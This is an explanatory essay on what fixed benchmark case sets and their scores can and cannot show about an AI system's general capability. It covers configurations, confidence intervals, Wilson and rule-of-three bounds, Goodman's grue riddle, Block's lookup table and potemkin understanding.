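# What a fixed set of test cases can show about an AI system's general capability

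## What does a score on a fixed set of cases measure?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks for testing AI systems, with rules for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to track their own progress, independent testers use them to rank systems from different companies, and buyers and governments consult the rankings when deciding what to adopt or regulate. The result is usually reported as a single percentage, which readers tend to take as evidence of a general ability, such as being able to program or reason like a graduate student. How well the percentage supports such a conclusion depends on how the tasks were chosen, how many there are, how many times the system attempted them, and exactly what the testers ran.

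### One hundred cases

Suppose a team wants to know how well an AI system repairs faulty programs. The team picks 25 kinds of fault, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and plants each kind in four short programs, making 100 tasks. For each task, the team writes instructions and a set of automatic checks that a correct repair must pass. The system attempts every task once, and 92 of its repairs pass all their checks.

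Each task, with its input, its conditions and a rule for scoring the result, is a *case*. Papers also use the terms "item", "question" or "problem". *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item". The 100 cases form a *case set*, and the four cases that share a kind of fault form a *task family*. Results within a family tend to agree, since a system that can repair one loop that stops too early can probably repair the other three.

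A *run* is one attempt by the system at one case. The team made 100 runs, one per case. The *scorer* is whatever applies the scoring rule. Here it is a set of automatic checks, but it can also be a person or a second AI model with a marking guide. The *score* is the final number, here 92 passes out of 100, or 92%.

Some scores include partial credit instead of only counting passes. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes three sets of programming tasks. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, a system makes three attempts at each of 66 tasks, and each attempt passes or fails. In FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a solution scores zero if it fails a blocking check and between 70% and 100% otherwise, so an average of 80% does not mean that the system solved 80% of the tasks.

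A case set also needs a *version*, because its maintainers change it. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands into a computer, the maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed nineteen others and changed the time and memory available. Two Terminal-Bench scores may therefore come from different tasks. The team's result is 92% on version 1.0 of its set.

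### The configuration behind the score

The 92% is the score of the *configuration* the team ran, and the model's name identifies only part of that configuration. The full configuration includes a particular snapshot of the model, a prompt, a set of tools and the software that connects the model to them, sampling settings (which control how randomly the model chooses its words), and limits on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks, treats one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two separate configurations.

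In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings, which control how much text the model works through before it answers. Its score on the firm's index of general ability ranged from 58 to 66. This eight-point range was larger than the model's lead over second-place Claude Opus 5, which was three points at the highest setting.

Less visible settings also affect scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the prompt template together with the position in the output where the scorer looked for an answer, and found a spread of 56 points on a single test. Most of that spread came from mismatched combinations, in which the scorer was in effect looking in the wrong place. Among the three combinations that did match, the spread was two points. Faulty set-ups can therefore change a score greatly, but the two-point spread is more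 relevant to ordinary practice, and it is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

When an AI system works on a computer over many steps, its score can depend even on the computer's resources. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same model and connecting software on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six allowances of computing resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest limits. A generous allowance reduced crashes and also let the model take approaches that a tight one ruled out, such as installing large software libraries before starting work. The connecting software can also change the result, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for pairs of model and connecting software.

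Sometimes it is unclear which model's work a score reflects. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that border on biology or computer security, so in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing firm Vals AI let two other Anthropic models step in when Fable 5.1 refused. On SRE Bench, they helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when Vals AI counted every assisted task as a failure. The higher score describes a service that a customer can use, while the lower one describes what Fable 5.1 finished without assistance.

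Nobody can say what the 92% measures without a record of the configuration that produced it, and outsiders cannot always determine that configuration. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) lists the model identifier that its testers requested and the settings they sent, but reports that they could not verify which version the provider served. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record at least the model version, the provider, the exact evaluation code and all the settings.

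### Three conclusions from one number

Even with the configuration written down, people who quote the 92% may mean different things. They may mean that the system passes 92% of these 100 cases, that it would pass about 92% of similar cases, or that it has a general ability to repair programs.

The pass rate on these 100 cases takes the least evidence to establish. The team only has to trust its scorer, know its configuration and count the passes. But AI systems often give different results when they attempt the same case again, so the count of 92 describes one set of attempts, and the team can only estimate the system's expected pass rate on the 100 cases. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores from single runs on a set of software repairs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

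The team usually cares about the pass rate on similar cases, since it already has working versions of the 100 programs. To estimate that rate, the team must first define what counts as similar. This definition sets the *target population*, which is all the cases, tested or not, about which the team wants to draw a conclusion. The team must then show that the 100 cases represent that population. If it chose faults for which automatic checks were easy to write, the 92% may hold only for easily checked faults, and rerunning the same 100 cases cannot show whether it holds for others.

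A *capability* is a lasting ability that nobody observes directly and that is meant to explain and predict success across many cases, including cases that look quite different. A system that knows how to repair programs should also be able to repair longer programs, programs in other languages and kinds of fault that were not in the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, says that inferring "has strong reasoning ability" from "passed 430 of 500 questions" is a larger leap than predicting results on more questions of the same kind, and that greater statistical precision does not justify it. The chapter imagines a programming benchmark whose tasks come from a popular tutorial website. The scores are perfectly stable, but the best models are those whose training data included the website, so their scores reflect memory of particular solutions.

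A score can measure something other than what its label suggests. Many people have treated the total score on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, as a gauge of general ability. Paquin (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models to MMLU's 14,042 questions and concluded that the total mainly reflects fact retrieval rather than reasoning. Paquin estimates that someone who used the total to shortlist 50 models for work heavy in reasoning would leave out about 22% of the models they would have chosen using only the science and mathematics questions. MMLU's large number of questions did not prevent this problem.

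*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that claiming a capability requires a theory of the ability, along with test results of the kinds that the theory connects to it. The theory must state what the ability is, how it relates to other abilities and why anyone should believe in it. Few benchmarks come with anything like that, so some of their makers claim less. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for example, presents its scores as evidence of observed performance, not of underlying competence.

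### Samples and their uncertainty

Statistics can help only with the step from 100 cases to similar cases, and explaining how requires four terms. A *distribution* describes which cases can occur and how often. If loops that stop too early make up a tenth of the faults that programmers meet, they make up a tenth of the distribution of faults. A *random sample* is a set of cases picked from the distribution by chance alone, so common kinds of case are more likely to appear in it than rare ones.

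Scores vary from one random sample to another. If the team repeatedly drew 100 new cases and scored the same configuration on each batch, it might see 92%, then 88%, then 93%, even though the system had not changed. The *standard error* measures the typical distance between such scores and the true pass rate over the whole population. A small standard error means that another sample would probably have given a similar score.

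A *95% confidence interval* is a range that the team computes from its one sample, using a method whose ranges would contain the true pass rate for 95 of every 100 samples in the long run. For 92 passes in 100 independent random cases, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, and one standard formula gives an interval from roughly 85% to 96%. The team's own interval should be wider because its cases come in families of four and are therefore not independent.

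The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for a faulty scorer or a sample from the wrong population. The second problem is common because most benchmarks are not random samples of any population. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that benchmark makers tend to gather whatever suitable material already exists.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has formally named two of the things that 92% may mean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on exactly the cases in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential cases similar to those in the set. Both are pass rates, though generalized accuracy covers a larger collection of cases,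 so neither is a capability in the sense above.

The same score can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the cases are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from how the system's performance varies between attempts, and enough repeated runs can make it as small as anyone likes. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the set could have contained other cases, and beyond a certain point only more cases can reduce that uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, adds that the usual calculation, which treats the cases as a random sample, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

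Keller and colleagues applied the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) describes GPQA-Diamond as a set of 198 multiple-choice questions at doctoral level in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard collects tasks that language models once found particularly difficult, with an emphasis on reasoning in several steps. Global-MMLU Lite is a smaller, multilingual version of MMLU. In the GPQA-Diamond results, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. NIST concludes that two models may differ significantly (by more than chance would readily explain) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which matters to anyone who reads rankings.

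Suppose system A passes 92 of the team's 100 cases and system B passes 89, and both give the same results every time. A is certainly better on these 100 cases. But suppose the two systems disagree on only nine cases, of which A passes six and B passes three. A fair coin tossed nine times gives a split at least as uneven as six to three about half the time. B could easily come out ahead on another 100 cases, so the team has no good grounds for saying that A is better at repairing programs of this sort.

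NIST AI 800-3 also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If its extra assumptions hold, this technique gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy from the same data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, and it identified GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions as particularly hard for the 22 models.

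NIST lets the evaluator choose between the two accuracies and asks only that the evaluator state the choice. The team's choice depends on how it plans to use the system. If the team needed the system only for these 100 programs, benchmark accuracy would be the right measure. If it plans to give the system new programs, it needs generalized accuracy, and the 92% then has a margin of error of several points on either side.

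## Why does passing every case not prove general understanding?

If the team's system had passed all 100 cases instead of 92, that still would not prove that it understands how programs go wrong. A system that could repair only these 25 kinds of fault would also have passed every case, and so would one that repairs any fault in a short program but fails on long ones. The team therefore could not tell from the 100 passes whether its system would repair the next long program.

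Passing 100 test cases does not logically determine how a system will do on cases the team has not tried. Any ten untried cases have 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures, and all of them are consistent with the 100 passes. They would still be consistent with 100,000 passes. To treat some patterns as likelier than others, the team needs assumptions about how the untested cases resemble the tested ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* writes this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A.

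### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how hard it is to justify assumptions of this kind. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people infer that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", using some future moment t. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". Yet the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be blue, and the second predicts that it will be green. Examining more emeralds before t does not help, because any that are green will also be grue.

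Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why the observations support one hypothesis and not the other. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched because people have used it in many successful predictions, while nobody has used "grue" in any. Other philosophers rely more on background theory, such as the fact that an emerald's colour comes from its chemistry, which does not depend on when somebody examines it.

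*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to AI tests. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the text needed to answer it. An evaluator could call this "general legal reasoning", "answering supplied-text legal questions" or "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit the scores, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them. Adding more questions that supply the needed text may not help the evaluator tell which description is right.

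This version is in one way harder than Goodman's, because "answering questions about a supplied text" is an ordinary description of a common skill, while "grue" is so contrived that hardly anyone is tempted to use it. Entrenchment therefore gives no reason to prefer "legal reasoning" to that description.

Reynolds does not offer a general solution to the riddle, but proposes that evaluators state exactly which extension they are making and look for evidence that the differences that could defeat it do not. That evidence can come from testing the target cases directly, varying a suspect feature, background knowledge about which features matter, or repeating the test with new kinds of material. If the team wants to claim that its system repairs programs in general, it could start by testing whether length matters, taking faults that the system already repairs and planting them in programs fifty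 times as long.

### Block's lookup table

Goodman's riddle is about which cases a system will pass. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a system could pass every possible case without being intelligent. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

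Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies in a list of conversations. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, since there are finitely many words and a typist has limited speed, so a large team could in principle write down every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It replies sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, whose brilliant games aren't evidence that he plays well.

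If Block is right, no pattern of behaviour logically guarantees intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour. He allows that a machine or a Martian could be intelligent without working like a human brain, and his argument excludes only certain processes, such as searching a list. Some philosophers deny that even these processes rule out intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's list-searching machine, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

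Block says the machine only needs to be logically possible, even if it is too large to build, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He works with an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

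For anyone judging a real system, though, it matters a great deal whether such a list could be built. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation it could support. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second and that the whole universe could be used for storage, down to the smallest scale physics recognises. The list would run out after about 37 seconds, or about 27 once he allowed for the time signals take to cross the store. At his rate, each extra second makes the list roughly 100,000 times longer. Shieber accepts that passing the test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still show whether the extra conditions hold.

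These calculations apply to open conversation, where the judge may say anything. A list covering the team's 100 known cases needs only 100 entries, and a system that had stored those repairs would pass every case. The physical impossibility of Block's machine therefore doesn't rule out memorization on a fixed set whose answers the system may have seen.

A system that passes every case could also lie somewhere between a list and general understanding. Block imagined a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks. Modern language models are not complete lists of their training text. Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text ran to several terabytes, 30 to 100 times more. Such a model must compress what it reads, but it can still memorise particular test questions.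 Compression by itself is not understanding, since ordinary file-compression software does it too.

### What a pass is worth

Passes can be strong evidence of general understanding without proving it. A result favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is 1, the result does not help to decide between the hypotheses.

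Suppose the team is weighing two hypotheses. The general hypothesis is that the system passes 95% of cases of any kind. The narrow hypothesis is that it passes 95% of cases in the tested format (a short program with one planted fault) and 40% of cases outside it. If the team runs 100 more cases in the tested format, any result has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The new cases give a better estimate of the pass rate in that format, but they provide no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

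Ten cases outside the format do much more. If the system passes nine of them, the likelihood ratio is

(0.95⁹ × 0.05) ÷ (0.40⁹ × 0.60) ≈ 200

in favour of the general hypothesis. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 2.375 and each failure divides it by 12, so the conclusion changes quickly with the number of passes:

| Passes out of ten | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Evidence favours |
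|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.01% | general, 5,710 to 1 |
| 9 | 31.5% | 0.16% | general, 200 to 1 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 1.1% | general, 7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.2% | narrow, 4 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 11.1% | narrow, 116 to 1 |

The team's confidence in the general hypothesis should then depend on how plausible it was before the test. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the team began at 20 to 1 against the general hypothesis, nine passes bring it to about 10 to 1 in favour. If the team began at 1,000 to 1 against, the general hypothesis is still less likely than the alternative.

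The figure of 200 also depends heavily on the pass rate that the narrow hypothesis predicts outside the format. If that rate were 80% instead of 40%, the same nine passes would favour the general hypothesis by only 1.2 to 1. The calculation also treats the ten cases as independent, which they would not be if they all came from one family. And it compares only the hypotheses that the team thought of. If the ten new cases are all long programs, a system that handles short and long programs, but only in the language tested, should do just as well as a general one. Goodman's problem then arises again for language, and the team has to rely on background knowledge or test another language.

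### Potemkin understanding

A likelihood ratio also depends on who is taking the test. Many benchmarks borrow their questions from human exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that those exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

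Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that labels each relevant text as a valid instance (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A person who answers a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l, and the same test works for them if F_l equals F_h. But if F_l contains an interpretation that is right on S and wrong elsewhere, a model can pass the test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the false-front villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

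To test whether models can use the concepts they define, researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of both the generation and editing tasks. They got about 28% of the classification tasks wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The researchers reported this as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean chance. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

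Defining a concept is a limited test of understanding, so the researchers simulated a stricter one, in which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples than models that only had to define the concept.

In another experiment, when a model answered an MMLU exam question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and then grade the answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers, to catch a grader that approved everything. On the scale where 1 means chance, the average failure rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because it doesn't count wrong answers that the model accepts. But it also counts every grading error as a failure to understand, and a model may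 understand a subject and still grade carelessly.

A critical reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the assumption that a correct definition proves understanding in people, since students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply. The most serious gap in the study is that it tested no people for comparison. The researchers only judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors they saw. The reply also halves the error rates for all three tasks to undo the doubling, but only the classification rate had been doubled, so the 40% figures for the other two tasks stand.

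The reply also points out that two of the tests rank o3-mini and GPT-4o in opposite orders. In a separate check, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, almost never contradicted itself (0.03 on the scale where 1 means chance), while GPT-4o often did (0.64). But in the experiment with exam questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.46). If both tests measured depth of understanding, they should rank the models in the same order.

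The results still support a narrower finding, that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that exam scores predict results on more questions of the same kind, and object only to inferring understanding from them.

The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, warns against reading older failures as facts about current systems, which can reason at length and use tools in ways that earlier ones could not. It does not settle whether the older failures would recur. No one seems to have published a repeat of the potemkin experiments on 2026 models, so the 40% should not be quoted as a current rate.

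### Is the standard higher for machines?

Nobody has ever proved that another person understands something. Teachers and employers infer it from what people do, usually in far fewer than 100 cases. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues that we should judge machines the same way, and that by reasonable standards current AI systems are already generally intelligent. Its central point, as quoted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." The commentary adds that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

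The likelihood example partly supports this, because narrow hypotheses make success across many unlike tasks improbable. Some of the successes also involved answers a system could not have looked up. Gilestro cites a 2026 project in which an AI research agent worked through 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found new solutions to five, which mathematicians then verified.

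Gilestro also urges sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds, and to choose one that would count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Otherwise, they can explain away any success. Gilestro describes how critics did this for decades with crows that made hooked tools, attributing each new feat to instinct, then to conditioning, then to some specialised adaptation. No evidence could ever confirm or rule out a "real understanding" that made no difference to what a system does or how it works.

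The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, gives the best answer to the charge of a double standard. When a person answers well, the listener's evidence includes the knowledge that a human brain produced the answer. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been filling shops with convincing imitations. The evidence people use to judge each other looks weak only because they had most of it before the conversation began.

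Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people who understand what a haiku is can define one, and that 10% of people who do not understand can recite a definition anyway. A correct definition from a person then favours understanding by 9 to 1. Now suppose that a model has read thousands of definitions and would give a correct one 90% of the time whether or not it could write a haiku. A correct definition from that model has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence of understanding. It is therefore fair to treat the two answers differently. By the same reasoning, a sceptic must also accept tests that a model without understanding would probably fail.

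Maudlin says that no quality of output could be enough on its own, because a lookup table could produce the same output. He thinks the system must also work in a way that is suitably similar to the way people do, and he grants that nobody yet knows how people do it. His standard is meaningful, but nobody can apply it yet. Chen and colleagues start from a definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. That can be tested, but Block's machine would meet it for every task that consists of typed questions and answers. Taken at face value, the definition is a claim about pass rates over an enormous population of tasks, and it leaves open whether a system that met it would understand anything.

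Evidence about a system's inner workings could help show whether it has general understanding, and Gilestro proposes weighing it together with behaviour. Researchers have trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then recovered the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. Others watched a small network learn modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times) and saw it change from memorising sums to calculating them with a general method. A test containing only sums the network had memorised could not have revealed that change. Gilestro accepts that the methods for reading networks are new and contested, and that recovering the board from a model's activity does not settle whether the model understands the game.

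## What do the passes say about similar cases not tested?

Testing 100 cases of one kind can teach the team a good deal about further cases of that kind, though little about understanding. If the 100 cases were picked at random, the team can calculate how far its 92% is likely to be from the pass rate on all such cases. The mathematics is old, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply it to language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, asks readers to imagine that the questions in a test came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. NIST later called the average result over that population generalized accuracy.

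### From 92 passes to a margin of error

Let p be the true pass rate over the target population, and count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. A randomly drawn case gives 1 with probability p, so the average result is p. The variance is the average squared distance from p. A pass lies 1 − p away and a failure lies p away, so the variance of one result is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes in n cases has variance np(1 − p). Turning that number into a rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

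SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The team does not know p, so it uses the observed 0.92 and gets a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08/100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases because n is under the square root. The figures that follow do not account for the team's families of four, so they are somewhat too precise for its set.

For large n, the scores from repeated samples roughly follow a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore 92% ± 5.3 points (86.7% to 97.3%). Shrinking the margin to one point would take about 2,830 cases.

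This normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is flawed because it uses the standard error for a pass rate of 92% to assess every other possible rate. If the true rate were 97.3%, the standard error would be 1.6 points, so the interval includes 97.3% even though a score of 92% would be more than three standard errors below it. If the true rate were 86%, the standard error would be 3.5 points and a score of 92% would be ordinary, yet the interval excludes 86%.

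The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, judges each possible rate by its own standard error. It keeps every p for which the observed rate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving this for 92 passes in 100 gives an interval from 85.0% to 95.9%. Its midpoint is 90.4%, not 92%, because it is a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, as *Intervalles de confiance pour une proportion* (2015) shows. The weight on 50% shrinks as n grows. Agresti and Coull found a shortcut that comes close to Wilson's result, which adds two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures and then uses the normal formula. For the team, this gives 94 passes out of 104 and an interval from 84.7% to 96.1%.

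### Small sets and high scores

Miller recommends the normal interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many of the tests people now care about are small because good cases are expensive. MLE-bench, for instance, has 75 machine-learning competitions. A set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

Bowyer and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated tests with known pass rates. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 cases, normal intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the observed results,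 also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well at every size.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all pass rates, and it is larger near 100%, where strong systems score. If the true pass rate is 98%, a system will pass all 100 cases in about 13% of samples (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.133). Each time, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true rate. An interval that should miss the true rate 5% of the time therefore misses it at least 13% of the time.

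Other simulations gave similar results. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that, with 20 cases, normal intervals contained the true rate 85.1% of the time on average, and Wilson intervals 95.3%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two most widely used methods, the normal interval and the basic bootstrap, performed worst of those it compared. Coverage was also erratic, dropping sharply at some sample sizes.

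Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many cases make the normal interval safe. They argue that nobody needs such a number, since the better methods are just as easy to run and perform no worse on large sets. The choice of method matters a great deal for a perfect score, but for the team's 92% it moves each end of the interval by less than two points, which matters only if a decision depends on a threshold in that range.

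### What a perfect score rules out

Had the system passed all 100 cases, the team would want to know how high its failure rate could still be. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of passing n independent cases in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as q rises, and the upper bound is the q at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 cases the bound is 2.95%. A system that fails 2.95% of the time would still get a clean sheet on one set of 100 in every twenty, and a worse system would do so less often. The team can therefore reject higher failure rates with 95% confidence. (Wilson's interval for the same result starts at a pass rate of 96.3%, so it allows failure rates up to 3.7%. It is a little more cautious because it is two-sided.)

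For small q, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is easy to remember, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it as the "rule of three" to surgeons who had begun to report operations with no deaths or complications.

| Cases, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | 3/n |
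|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

To show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time, the team needs 299 passes and no failures. One failure among the 299 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the team would then need 473 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

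These bounds allow for many failures at the scale on which companies use AI systems. Over a million uses, a failure rate of 2.95% means 29,500 failures. The 100 passes are compatible with that many failures or with none. Lowering the bound to 100 failures in a million uses would take nearly 30,000 passes in a row, which is far more cases than most benchmarks contain.

### Adding what the team already knew

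The 2.95% bound doesn't account for what the team knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge through a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that describes what the team believed beforehand. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a + b cases, of which a failed. After r failures in n new cases, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). With no failures, its mean is a/(a + b + n), which is the probability that the next case fails.

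Here are the results for the same 100 passes under four priors:

| Prior for the failure rate | Chance that the next case fails | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 19): around 5%, held loosely | 0.83% | 2.5% |
| Beta(5, 95): around 5%, held firmly | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Statisticians use both of the first two priors to represent ignorance, yet one gives a bound 50% larger than the other. With 92 passes and eight failures, the choice between them would hardly matter, and the first would give an interval almost identical to Wilson's. When there are no failures, the data can't rule out failure rates very close to zero, so the prior's shape near zero strongly affects the bound.

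Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that analysts should use what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. With a prior centred on the old agent's record, the bound falls to 0.11%. That lower bound depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. A team that bases its prior on the previous version of its AI system makes the same kind of assumption.

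Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in further calculations as if it were a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% when the rule-of-three bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% when the rate was the average of a posterior that drew on medical experts' advice. The pessimistic figure for the test had made the illness look less likely. For the million uses, the first prior in the table gives an expected 9,800 failures. The team should plan for that number, and use the bound when it asks how bad things could be.

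### How the cases got into the set

All these formulas assume random sampling. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists three conditions that together justify inferring expected performance from a score: the cases are independent of the system, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The standard error addresses only the third condition.

Few benchmarks use randomly drawn test cases. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking whatever material was easy to get, and 27.0% used it for part of the set. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

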